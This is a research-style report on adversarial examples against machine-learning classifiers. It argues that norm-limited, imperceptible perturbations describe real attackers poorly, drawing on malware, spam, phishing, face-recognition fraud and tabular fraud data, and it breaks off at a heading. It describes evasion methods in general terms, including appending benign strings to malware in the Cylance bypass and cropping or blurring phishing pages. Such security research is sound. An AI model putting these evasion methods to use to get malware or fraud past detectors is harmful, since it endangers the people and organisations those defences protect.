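# Adversarial attacks whose inputs need not look unchanged to a person

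## What work does similarity do in the usual definition of an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker designs to make a machine-learning model err. Researchers have studied such inputs mostly in images, and have mostly limited the attacker to changes that a person would not notice. Many real attackers face no such limit. A malware author needs a program that still runs, and a fraudster needs a payment worth more than it costs to make. Neither has much reason to care whether the result resembles the original.

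In the best-known adversarial example, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014) shifted every pixel value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The two images look identical to a person, but GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network of the time, changed its classification to "gibbon" with high confidence (OpenAI, *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples*, 2017).

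*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) describes a simulated attack on detectors that look for malicious PDF files by counting about 100 structural keywords. Removing an embedded object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, but adding objects is easy, so the attacker could only increase the counts. Five to ten additions got almost every malicious file past a linear detector (one that adds up weighted counts) when the detector was set to raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files. The attacker needs the file to carry a working exploit, but its appearance doesn't matter because no person compares it with the original.

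Both models are classifiers, functions that take an input and return one of a fixed set of labels. A classifier receives a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes the input, such as the panda's pixel values or the PDF's keyword counts. The detector turns this list into a score and reports malware when the score is above a threshold. The inputs that score exactly at the threshold form the decision boundary, and an evasion attack moves an input across it without changing the model's training.

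How easily an attacker can cross the decision boundary depends partly on their access to the model. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its learned parameters, while a black-box attacker can only send it queries. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, complains that papers use "black box" for quite different amounts of access. In the PDF experiments, Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute detector on 100 files labelled with the real detector's answers. Attacks computed on the substitute succeeded only slightly less often than white-box attacks.

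### The standard problem

Most research on adversarial examples poses the attacker's task like this:

$$\max_{\delta} \; L(x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original feature vector, $y$ is its correct label and $\delta$ is the change the attacker adds. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from $y$. The norm $\|\delta\|_p$ measures the size of the change, and the attacker's budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest size allowed. The inputs within this budget form the norm ball around $x$. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) found these rules, stated or implied, in well over fifty papers on defences.

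The letter $p$ specifies how the change is measured. Suppose the input has three numbers and the attacker changes them by $\delta = (0.3,\, 0,\, -0.4)$. L0 counts the entries that changed, which gives 2. L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, which gives 0.7; in the PDF attack it is the number of added keywords. L2 is straight-line length, $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.16} = 0.5$. L∞ is the largest single change, 0.4. Under an L0 limit of 2, the attacker may change any two of the numbers by any amount but must leave the third as it is. Under an L∞ limit of 0.4, the attacker may change all three numbers, each by at most 0.4.

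Small changes to each of the thousands of numbers in an image can add up to a large change in a model's output. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this for a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$. If the attacker shifts each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by $\varepsilon m n$. The output change grows with $n$, while the L∞ size of the input change stays at $\varepsilon$. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way, which would explain how an invisible change can make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon.

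Finding the worst change exactly is computationally intractable in general, so attackers approximate. For each number in the input, the gradient of the loss tells them whether raising that number raises the loss, and how fast. The fast gradient sign method, which produced the gibbon, takes one step of size $\varepsilon$ in the direction that the signs of the gradient indicate. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps, and whenever a step leaves the norm ball it moves the input back to the nearest allowed point:

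$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ stands for the moving back. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran this from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and kept arriving at nearly the same loss. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

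### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

The usual score for a defence is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Mądry and colleagues reported that their network correctly classified 87.3% of ordinary images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy fell to 45.8% under a 20-step attack that could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

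A robust accuracy means little without its $\varepsilon$. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), one training method scored 46.95% at a budget of 8/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. The figure is also an upper bound, since a stronger attack may find errors that a weaker one missed. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than first reported. Scores have risen slowly since 2017. *Auto-ART* (2026) took ten CIFAR-10 models from the public leaderboard RobustBench, with listed robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69% at 8/255. The model at 70.69% does not hold the record, since *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists what appears to be the same model in fifth place.

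The defence behind the 2017 figure is adversarial training, which means training the model on attacked inputs with their correct labels. In each round the procedure attacks the current model, then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss on the attacked inputs. Mądry and colleagues wrote the whole thing as one nested problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

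The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum, taken over the average loss on the training examples, is the defence. In early trials on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues trained on even the one-step attack, which takes little compute, and cut the error rate under that same attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Robustness tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (2026) found a substantial loss even when it compared robust models with undefended ones of the same architecture.

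The phrase "with their correct labels" is odd, though, because adversarial training generates millions of new inputs and no person looks at them. Where do the labels come from?

### Two jobs for one inequality

The formula uses the original image's label, $y$, as the correct label for $x+\delta$ without checking that it still applies. The limit on the distance between the two images justifies reusing the label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, explicitly assumed that a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image". Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training as replacing the human labeller with a heuristic one "that copies labels from nearby points".

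Besides fixing the correct label, similarity serves to hide the attack. The attacker has to get the input past a person as well as the model, so the person must not notice the change. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) take this view in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*. If someone at an airport recognises a disguise, they argue, the guards can detain the wearer regardless of the face-recognition system's output. Mądry and colleagues likewise chose their allowed changes to capture "perceptual similarity" between images.

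Stealth and labelling call for different limits on $\varepsilon$, but they are easy to confuse because a change that nobody can see normally serves both purposes. For stealth, $\varepsilon$ should be below whatever the eye can detect. For labelling, Goodfellow argues that it should be as large as possible while the right answer stays the same, because a larger ball contains more inputs to test the model on. He calls the idea that perturbations ought to be imperceptible a common misconception, and says researchers would rather test on every possible input if they had a way to label them all.

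Practice on handwritten digits supports his view. Pixel values there run from 0 to 1, and the usual budgets let an attacker change each pixel by up to 0.25 or 0.3. The resulting grey smudges are obvious, but people can still read the digits. The upper limit on the budget has nothing to do with stealth either. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which has no correct digit.

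Even for images, a norm is an imperfect test of whether two inputs look alike and whether they share a label. Sharif and colleagues cite slightly shifted and rotated photographs that look much like the originals but lie far outside any customary norm ball. In their own user study, they altered about 4% of the pixels in images of digits, a proportion comparable to that in earlier attacks. The altered images were still inside the ball, but people gave them the original label only 3% of the time, so that label was usually wrong.

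Without the limit $\varepsilon$, the attacker in the panda problem could submit a photograph of a real gibbon. The network would correctly label it "gibbon", but the formula would count this as an error because it still uses "panda" as the right answer. The definition therefore needs $\varepsilon$, or something in its place, to distinguish mistakes from correct answers.

The PDF problem also still makes sense without a similarity requirement. Biggio and colleagues did set a maximum distance, of up to 50 added keywords, and their formula looks much like the standard one. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a review of PDF attacks, reports that researchers usually solve it by projected gradient descent too. But the maximum represents the attacker's effort, much as in the cost-based studies of spam filtering from 2004 and 2005. A separate rule, that the attacker can only add to the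 file, keeps the file malicious. Whatever made it malicious is still there, whether the attacker adds five keywords or a thousand. This assumes that someone can build a working file to match the altered counts, which Biggio and colleagues considered straightforward for their features and harder for some others. Similarity isn't needed for stealth either, because no person inspects the file.

### The narrow definition and the broad one

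Sharif and colleagues write the usual, narrow definition as three conditions. For a classifier $F$, an original $x$ of class $c_x$ and a distance measure $D$, the input $\hat{x}$ is an adversarial example if

$$F(x) = c_x, \qquad F(\hat{x}) \neq c_x, \qquad D(x, \hat{x}) \le \varepsilon$$

The usual definition of an adversarial example has three conditions: the model classifies the original input correctly, it gives the altered input $\hat{x}$ a different label, and the two inputs are close. None of these conditions mentions the true class of $\hat{x}$, so the definition relies on closeness to imply that the true class has not changed. This narrow usage is still current. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens by defining an adversarial example as a natural-looking input made by a small, well-crafted perturbation of a real one.

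The similarity requirement became the norm through two image papers. Szegedy and colleagues, who introduced the term "adversarial example" in 2013, searched for the smallest change that would make a network give a label of their choosing. For every network and every sample they studied, they found a change that was hard to see. The timing mattered because, as Goodfellow recalls, models had only just begun to match people on some benchmarks around 2013. Before that, mistakes were normal and hardly anybody was interested in one more kind. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced an attack that took little computation and, with the norm ball, a way to score defences automatically, so anyone could run the test, compare results and publish. Gilmer and colleagues note that this new literature developed mostly without close connections to the older security research on spam and malware, which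 carried on separately.

Goodfellow, who says he coined the term while helping to write the 2013 paper, has since argued for a broader meaning. The definition he helped draft for OpenAI covers any input that "an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a ...". The input does not have to be based on an original or resemble one. Goodfellow counts his own phone picture of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material", because he had looked for a setting that would fool the model. He also judges mistakes against correct behaviour rather than human perception, since people fall for illusions too. Failed attempts still count under his definition, so a model's error rate on adversarial examples can be meaningfully measured. Under the narrow definition that rate is always 100%, because only inputs that fool the model qualify.

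Only the broad sense of "adversarial example" covers a malicious program written from scratch to evade a detector, so this report uses that sense from here on. Despite its faults, the norm ball specified in a single inequality what the attacker may submit and what the right answer is. The broad definition specifies neither, so anyone who adopts it has to define both for each application, starting with what the attacker can submit.

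## Which attackers do not need their input to look unchanged?

Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by their action space, the set of inputs that an attacker can choose from. They describe five, which differ in whether the attacker must start from an input that somebody else picked and in what the finished input must preserve.

Under the strictest rules, called indistinguishable perturbation, the attacker receives an ordinary input and may change it only in ways that no person can detect. Under content-preserving perturbation, the attacker also starts from an input they didn't choose, but they can make changes as obvious as they like if they preserve the content. For example, a picture of a particular person must still clearly show that person.

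In the other three action spaces, the attacker can build the input from scratch. A non-suspicious input has to seem real to a person. A content-constrained input has to carry a payload, meaning content or function without which the attack would be pointless, such as an advertisement or working malware. An unconstrained input only has to produce the output the attacker wants.

| Action space | Starting point | What the input must keep | Role of any person who sees or hears it |
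|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | An ordinary input that the attacker did not choose | Everything a person could notice | Opponent, who might compare it with the original |
| Content-preserving perturbation | An ordinary input that the attacker did not choose | The particular content, such as one boxing match | Accomplice (viewers of a pirated stream) or bystander (people who come across an abusive picture) |
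| Non-suspicious input | Anything | The look or sound of a real input | Opponent, who must not become suspicious |
| Content-constrained input | Anything | A kind of content, or a function | Absent (malware) or bystander (recipients of spam) |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | Nothing | Absent |

Spam illustrates the difference between having to preserve content and only having to include some. A spammer who must deliver one particular message has to preserve it, but one who would be satisfied with any advertisement for the same shop can write a new one, and so has far more inputs to choose from.

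### Accomplices and bystanders

Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get the video past software that detects copyrighted material. Viewers who want to see the match will put up with strange cropping or a thick border, so the pirate has no reason to hide the changes from them. Gilmer and colleagues note that pirates already evade such software, often with large, obvious changes such as filming a television screen. Some have hidden films inside 360-degree videos.

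Someone who posts compromising pictures of a person to harass them may face a similar filter. The victim must still be recognisable, but the people who see the picture are neither helping the attacker nor guarding against the attack. Gilmer and colleagues also describe a troll who wants to get any objectionable picture onto a social network. The troll is content-constrained, and can replace a picture that the filter catches with a different one.

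Spammers have faced automatic filters for decades. Some put their text in images they design from scratch to defeat the filters, so the images have no original to resemble. Others deliberately misspell words that filters associate with spam. Recipients can see the odd spelling, but the advertisement still reaches them.

### A payload and no audience

Malware authors have more freedom still, because normally no person looks at the file. They can use any program that compiles and delivers the payload, and the more sophisticated ones already encrypt the payload and randomise the code that decrypts it. Gilmer and colleagues criticise two defence papers for assuming that the attacker takes a random malicious file and alters only a few of the features the detector extracts. They find it implausible that a malware author would accept such a limit.

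In 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Australian security company Skylight Cyber used Cylance PROTECT to show how simple such an attack can be. This commercial antivirus product used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or harmless, and the pair found that its model had a strong bias towards a particular video game, according to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. They appended text strings from the game's main program to the end of malicious files, which changed the files' scores enough to avoid detection without altering the malicious code. SC Media traced the bias to Cylance's programmers, who had whitelisted some of the game's files, perhaps to avoid false alarms.

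Reports of the success rate differ. Skylight's account, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, gives 100% for the top ten malicious programs of May 2019 and close to 90% for a larger sample of 384. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (CERT Coordination Center, 2019) gives about 85%, and 50% in Cylance's internal tests. Cylance also disputed Skylight's claim that the bypass was "universal". Even at 50%, an attacker with two malicious files could expect to get one through without rewriting the malware.

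Cylance released a patch three days after it learned of the problem. The company added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes notes on software vulnerabilities, expected the patch to stop the specific strings and to make similar tricks take more work. But it thought an attacker could "almost certainly" still fool the model by manipulating the remaining features. It inferred this from attacks on image models, and knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files restricts attackers more.

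The patch also illustrates another rule that Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers to state: who moves first. A defender who has already seen an attack can collect examples of it and retrain. In most papers on norm-ball defences, the defender must instead commit to one model that can withstand every later attack. Spam and malware are repeated games in which both sides keep adapting, so a defence that works against this year's attack can be worth having even if attackers eventually evade it.

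### Opponents who must not become suspicious

A disguise may have to fool a guard as well as a camera. Gilmer and colleagues imagine a group of people who are banned from an area and want to get any one member inside. The cameras match faces against a database of banned people. The guards don't know those faces, but they watch for odd behaviour and make sure that everyone's face is visible. The group can send whichever member is easiest to disguise, in any disguise that passes for a real, mostly uncovered face. The guards never saw the undisguised face, so the attackers gain nothing by keeping the disguise close to it. Without guards, the attack would be unconstrained, like that of a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition.

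Actual fraud against face recognition looks much like this. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes attacks on ID.me, a service that several state agencies used to verify people's identity. In the second half of 2020, the service found that people had tried to fool its checks more than 80,000 times with masks, deepfakes or pictures of somebody else, in order to claim pandemic unemployment benefits. US prosecutors later said that a New Jersey man had worn different wigs to get fake driving licences verified, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

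A phishing page, which imitates a company's login page to collect passwords, falls into two of the five categories. It needs a payload (a form that sends the victim's password to the attacker), and it has to look real enough that the victim fills in the form. But the victim doesn't normally have the genuine page open for comparison, so a cropped or slightly blurred logo may go unnoticed.

### How real attackers work

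The phishing page is also the subject of *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, one of the few attempts to find out how attackers evade a deployed model. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) wanted to know whether criminals use the optimisation methods that researchers study. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and harms, and could not find a real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. The database does include the Cylance bypass, which is an adversarial example in the broad sense, but it was a demonstration by researchers and NIST does not class it as an attack in the wild.

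Apruzzese and colleagues then asked a cybersecurity company for data from its phishing detector. The detector combines several models that analyse different aspects of a page's image, and it passes pages it is uncertain about to human analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues reasoned that pages built to confuse the detector might be among these. According to NIST, they identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 uncertain pages. Their slides from February 2023 give a higher number of uncertain pages, about 9,000 for July 2022 alone. Most of the uncertain pages were unlike anything in the training data.

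*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* reports that, in the 100 pages examined by hand, the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred parts of the image, with no sign of optimisation. The paper's website has screenshots of all 100 pages, so other researchers can check this interpretation.

The study is better evidence that crude methods work than that sophisticated ones are absent. The pile contained only pages with scores near the decision boundary. If an attacker had used gradients to push a page far across it, the detector would have confidently passed the page and no analyst would have seen it. A screenshot also doesn't show how the page was made. The slides' answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)". The crude pages had only made the detector uncertain, so some of them presumably failed once an analyst looked.

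In a 2021 competition, teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. Two teams won prizes using only their expertise in phishing. One came first with 320 queries, and the other came third with 608. However, the first-placed team was the last to submit, and the third-placed team was the first. Query counts don't include the hours people spend thinking, which may be the larger part of the effort.

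Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar point in an online discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote. He thinks optimising an adversarial example takes little effort compared with engineering a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving a recognisable trace. He also asked why a company should prioritise defending against this kind of attack when so many more common ones already succeed.

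Criminals can buy some of that engineering. In *Phishing Kits Uncovered*, written for the email-security vendor Cofense, Gannon (2025) says that phishing kits come with many ways of avoiding detection, while phishers have to add others by hand. One of the most common is to customise the content embedded in the email. Vendors have an interest in making threats sound serious, but Gannon's account fits the phishing study.

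Attackers often don't get the clear feedback that a black-box attack assumes, either. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defences as several layers that each combine machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, including attempts to learn about the system through repeated queries. Deep learning is used mostly in the last layer, which few events reach. A spammer has to get past every layer and may learn the outcome only after a delay, without knowing which part of the system was responsible.

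There is little other evidence on real attackers. Interviews with practitioners for *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) found real cases of semi-automated fraud against machine-learning systems. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) reviewed reports of several kinds of attack and found limited evidence that they occur in the real world. Companies have reasons not to disclose successful attacks and may never notice some of them, so the shortage of public cases is weak evidence that attacks are rare.

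Research has concentrated on computer vision and neural networks. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning or defences against them at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% focused on computer vision and 89% tested only neural networks. Many deployed detectors use other kinds of model or have parts that involve no learning.

### Does any attacker need an invisible change?

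Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need an indistinguishable perturbation, and found no compelling example. They grant that subtlety can be useful, since it gives the attacker some deniability and an attack may last longer if nobody notices it. But an attacker who can't make an invisible change can usually make a visible one, or start from a different input.

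An attacker strictly needs an invisible change only if they must use one particular input, someone can compare the result with the original, and any difference that person notices would ruin the attack. Among the examples that Gilmer and colleagues discuss, the adversarial licence plate comes closest to meeting these conditions. A driver wants a traffic camera to misread the plate, can't choose another one, and may have to show it to a police officer who stops the car for some other reason.

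They still don't find it convincing. People can review a camera's photographs, and anyone who wrongly receives the driver's ticket can challenge it in court, so a misreading will usually lead a person to look at the photograph. The driver would do better with something that makes the plate unreadable to people too, such as simulated mud or a spray that overexposes the plate in photographs. The police are also a weak reason to make the change invisible, because an officer at the roadside would probably accept any plate that looks normal. The input therefore only needs to be non-suspicious.

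Attackers in other popular examples also have easier options. Researchers often motivate their work with the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. That attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it without knowing any machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so self-driving cars have to cope with missing ones anyway. Another example is a cheque altered so that a cash machine reads a larger amount. A bank teller who compared the image with the transaction would notice the discrepancy, so traditional forgery might well be the better option.

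Standard definitions still include similarity. NIST defines adversarial examples as "similar to the original sample", for instance by some measure of distance. For cybersecurity, its taxonomy adds that they must respect the constraints of the application, such as those on network traffic or program files. None of the real-world cases it then describes, including the wigs and the blurred phishing pages, required an invisible change.

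This argument rests on examples, so a better example could overturn it. Apruzzese and colleagues object that Gilmer and colleagues deal mostly with computer vision and deep learning, and with papers from before 2018. A wider survey might strengthen the argument, though, because outside vision, often nobody looks at the input. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) similarly concludes that the most commonly studied kind of adversarial example is not a significant concern for deployed systems.

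### Attacks that take almost no skill

Attackers who don't have to stay near an original input can use very simple strategies. In the simplest, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits an ordinary, unmodified input and hopes that the model gets it wrong. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable because each made some mistakes on its test set.

The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classifies 87.3% of unmodified images correctly, so an attacker who submits ten random test images has a 74% chance of finding at least one error. Against a model with 95% accuracy, the chance would be 40%. Defences that reduce accuracy on unmodified images therefore make this attack easier. A malware author can use a similar attack without a test set, by writing several variants of a program and keeping the ones that the detector misses.

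Gilmer and colleagues found a harmless real-world example of this. "Not Hotdog" is a smartphone app that decides whether a picture contains a hot dog, and people on Twitter enjoyed posting its mistakes. Some staged their pictures, for instance with a dachshund in a hot-dog costume, but an ordinary granola bar and a traffic cone also fooled the app. These people had presumably never seen the model or its training data, and most probably had no expertise in machine learning.

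The paper therefore suggests, as a rule of thumb, that researchers should assume a defence makes a system less secure if it raises the error rate on ordinary test data. Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagrees in a subsection of his own. He doubts that the usual test set, a random sample of ordinary data, resembles what a deployed model will face. Security also depends on whether errors are easy to find, whether they can be repeated, and whether many models share them.

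He gives the fast gradient sign method as an example. For each image, the method produces a single point in the space of possible inputs. These points have no volume, so a random sample would practically never include one. But an attacker can compute them directly, and on most undefended models will very probably find an error. The fraction of the input space that a model gets wrong therefore matters little to the attacker.

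The two views suit different attackers. If an attacker can only try ordinary inputs, the ordinary error rate is the right measure and the rule of thumb holds, but an attacker who can search for errors may find them even when that rate is tiny. Gilmer and some of his colleagues had shown this on an artificial dataset, where an adversary reliably found errors in a model whose error rate on random data was below one in 100 million.

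Goodfellow's own suggestion is to choose a model according to how often attackers are likely to turn up. He uses a comparison that he had published with Kannan and Kurakin, in which one defended model was better than an undefended one only if at least 7.1% of inputs were attacks. That figure applies to a single type of norm-ball attack. Raff and colleagues later worked out a more general version. Suppose that an ordinary model has accuracy $A$, that a robust model loses $z$ of it, and that a share $p$ of all inputs are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. The two models are equally good when

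$$c_n(1-p)\,z = c_a\,p\,(A-z)$$

The left side is the cost of the robust model's extra mistakes on ordinary inputs, and the right side is the cost of the attacks it stops. The calculation overstates the robust model's benefit because it assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model does no worse on attacked inputs than on others. It also leaves out the cost of training.

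If the two kinds of error cost the same, the equation reduces to $z = Ap$. With an ordinary accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, a robust model is worth having only if its accuracy is at least 94.05%. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies shouldn't build one. They also point out that a successful fraud can cost far more than an honest mistake. If an attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the full equation lowers the minimum accuracy to 86.3%.

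But a model that is robust to one kind of attack may not stop others. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on the handwritten-digit network of Mądry and colleagues, then the leading defence under an L∞ limit. Other researchers had repeatedly failed to break it when they could change each pixel by at most 0.3. Gilmer and colleagues dropped this limit and required only that the digit stay clearly readable. This requirement stood in for the harasser's need to keep the victim recognisable.

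Their attack left the digit unchanged and altered the background freely. They counted every pixel brighter than 0.7, and any pixel within two steps of one, as part of the digit. The network's robust accuracy fell to 0%. This didn't surprise them, since Mądry and colleagues had trained the network only against small changes to each pixel. They suggest that a motivated attacker could mark out the background by hand in other kinds of picture.

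They also tried drawing a line across the image at a random angle, which requires no knowledge of the network's weights, architecture or training data. The median number of queries before the network made a mistake was 6. A website that bans people after their first prohibited upload might still stop such an attacker, so the attack's value depends on the system around the model.

Better defenses against small perturbations would probably not have helped against the background attack. The altered images were so far from the originals, in every norm, that a ball around an original large enough to contain its altered version would also have contained images of other digits. Adversarial training on a ball of that size would therefore have taught the network to mislabel those digits.

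## Why does a limit on distance describe these attackers badly?

Raising the distance limit doesn't help with fraud or credit data either. Fraud and credit models usually work on tabular data, meaning records with one column for each attribute.

An applicant earns $50,000 and asks for $20,000. The lender's software divides the loan by the income and stores the result, 0.4, as a third feature. It also divides the income by $100,000 and the loan by $50,000 to put them on similar scales, so the model receives (0.5, 0.4, 0.4). Suppose the applicant is a fraudster who will disappear with the money whatever the amount, so the lender should always refuse. A researcher tests the model with an L∞ limit of 0.05.

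The ball contains the point (0.5, 0.4, 0.35), which describes someone who earns $50,000, asks for $20,000 and has a loan-to-income ratio of 0.35. No applicant can have this record, because the software calculates the ratio from the income and the loan amount. The applicant could ask for $5,000 instead, but that ordinary application, (0.5, 0.1, 0.1), is 0.3 away, six times the limit. If the income stays the same, the ball covers only requests between $17,500 and $22,500.

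The ball therefore leaves out part of the feasible set (the inputs that the attacker could really produce) and includes inputs outside it. Changing the limit can't fix this. A limit of 0.3 would include the $5,000 request, but also (0.8, 0.1, 0.7), an applicant with an income of $80,000 whose $5,000 loan is listed as 70% of that income. A smaller limit would still leave the ball full of impossible records, because income and loan together determine the ratio. The feasible records form a two-dimensional surface inside a three-dimensional cube, so a point picked at random from the cube would almost never lie on it.

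Real records have more rules of this kind. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses records from the lender Lending Club, in which the monthly instalment must follow from the amount, the interest rate and the term. A $20,000 loan over 36 months at 1% a month costs $664.29 a month, so a record that gives $650 is wrong. The number of open accounts also can't exceed the total number of accounts. A lender can reject records that break such rules before they reach the model.

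### What robust accuracy in the ball measures

Let $S(x)$ be the set of inputs that an attacker may submit in place of the record $x$, whose right answer $y$ stays the same throughout. The exact robust accuracy of a model $f$ is then

$$\mathrm{Acc}(S) = \Pr_{(x,y)}\left[f(x') = y \ \text{ for every } x' \in S(x)\right]$$

Adding inputs to $S$ can lower robust accuracy but never raise it. Robust accuracy in the ball would therefore be a lower bound on accuracy against the real attacker if the ball contained the whole feasible set, and an upper bound if the feasible set contained the whole ball. In the loan example neither set contains the other, so robust accuracy in the ball provides neither bound.

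Two hypothetical models show how much the figures can differ. The first approves any application whose ratio contradicts the other two fields, perhaps because it never saw such a record in training, but otherwise correctly refuses the fraudster. The ball contains a contradictory record, so the model fails the test, but the fraudster cannot exploit the mistake. The second refuses every request of $10,000 or more and approves all smaller ones. It gives the right answer throughout the ball, but the fraudster can get approved by asking for $5,000.

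Some defences come with a certificate, a mathematical proof that no change within the distance limit can alter the model's output for a given input. The second model would qualify for a certificate here, and the proof would be correct, but the lender would still lose the $5,000.

Zeng and colleagues found both kinds of error on public financial data. A loan model looked safe when they ran an ordinary distance-limited attack and kept only the valid records it happened to produce, but attacks that followed the rules for valid records could easily fool it. When they ignored the rules, a payment-fraud model looked much weaker than it was against an attacker with realistic access.

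### Features that are not like pixels

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, imagine a fraudster who sends a $200 payment from an Android phone. They think that whether a change to $201 or to an iPhone is imperceptible is a badly defined question, and that it may not matter in any case. A change to $2,000 is easy to perceive, but the bank would presumably most want to stop a fraudster who gets that payment past the detector.

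The phone is the harder case, because a norm can only measure distance between numbers. If the lender numbers its categories 1 for Android, 2 for iPhone and 3 for laptop, an Android phone is closer to an iPhone than to a laptop only because of the order of the list. The usual alternative is one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the rest. Android becomes (1, 0, 0) and iPhone (0, 1, 0). Every switch is then the same size, because it changes two entries by 1 each. Any L∞ limit below 1 prevents the attacker from switching devices at all, but even a limit of 0.05 allows (0.95, 0.05, 0), which represents an impossible device that is 95% Android and 5% iPhone.

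Relying on distance can distort the results of an experiment. In *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) ran several attacks on models that predict people's incomes. The fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that works, never altered anyone's race, sex or marital status. He and colleagues concluded that these attacks couldn't change one-hot features, although they had appeared to leave alone the features that ought to stay fixed. A real applicant can easily tick a different box for marital status.

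Some newer tools try to improve the distance measure. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) accepts that Lp-limited changes frequently break the structure of tables. Its testing tool, AURORA, combines Euclidean distance for numerical features with Hamming distance, the number of entries that differ, for categorical ones. Attacks count in full up to a threshold and count for less beyond it. The threshold allows 2 for each categorical feature, so an attacker could change every category at once. AURORA can round values and restore valid categories before scoring a record. But as the paper describes the scoring, AURORA penalizes an invalid record only if it also lies beyond the threshold, so an impossible record close to the original would count in full.

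The size of the change a limit allows also depends on the choice of units. If a lender divides income by $100,000, a limit of 0.05 allows a change of $5,000. If the lender divides by $1 million instead, to make room for a few very rich applicants, the same limit allows $50,000. Researchers often put features on a common scale by dividing each one by its standard deviation, but that measures how much people differ from one another, which may be unrelated to how easily one person can change the feature.

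Some features are far harder to change than others. Zeng and colleagues point out that a borrower can influence the income they report and the amount, purpose and term of the loan, but can't edit a credit bureau's records or the platform's internal scores. Difficulty also depends on the direction of the change. A customer can empty a savings account in a minute but may need years to fill it. Every norm gives a change and its reverse the same size, even if it weights the features differently. Some defences train with a separate limit for each feature, but if each limit applies equally in both directions, they still treat emptying the account and filling it alike. Kireev and colleagues would replace distance with the attacker's cost, which can depend on direction.

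L∞ also ignores how many features change, which matters a great deal to an attacker who has to pay for each change.

A limit on distance also has to be measured from a starting point. The usual test takes a record from the test set and looks for errors near it, but a fraudster with a list of stolen cards can start from whichever card works best. Even if the limit matched the changes an attacker could make to each record, a robust accuracy of 95% would leave 5% of the starting points open to attack.

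In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022) call the attacker's budget in the standard problem "self-imposed". They acknowledge a debate over whether Lp norms are meaningful outside vision, but use them throughout their comparison of 576 attacks because existing attacks have converged on L0, L2 and L∞. A shared measure makes attacks easier to compare, but which attack performed best still depended heavily on the dataset, the choice of norm and whether the model had been adversarially trained.

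### When an analyst reads the record

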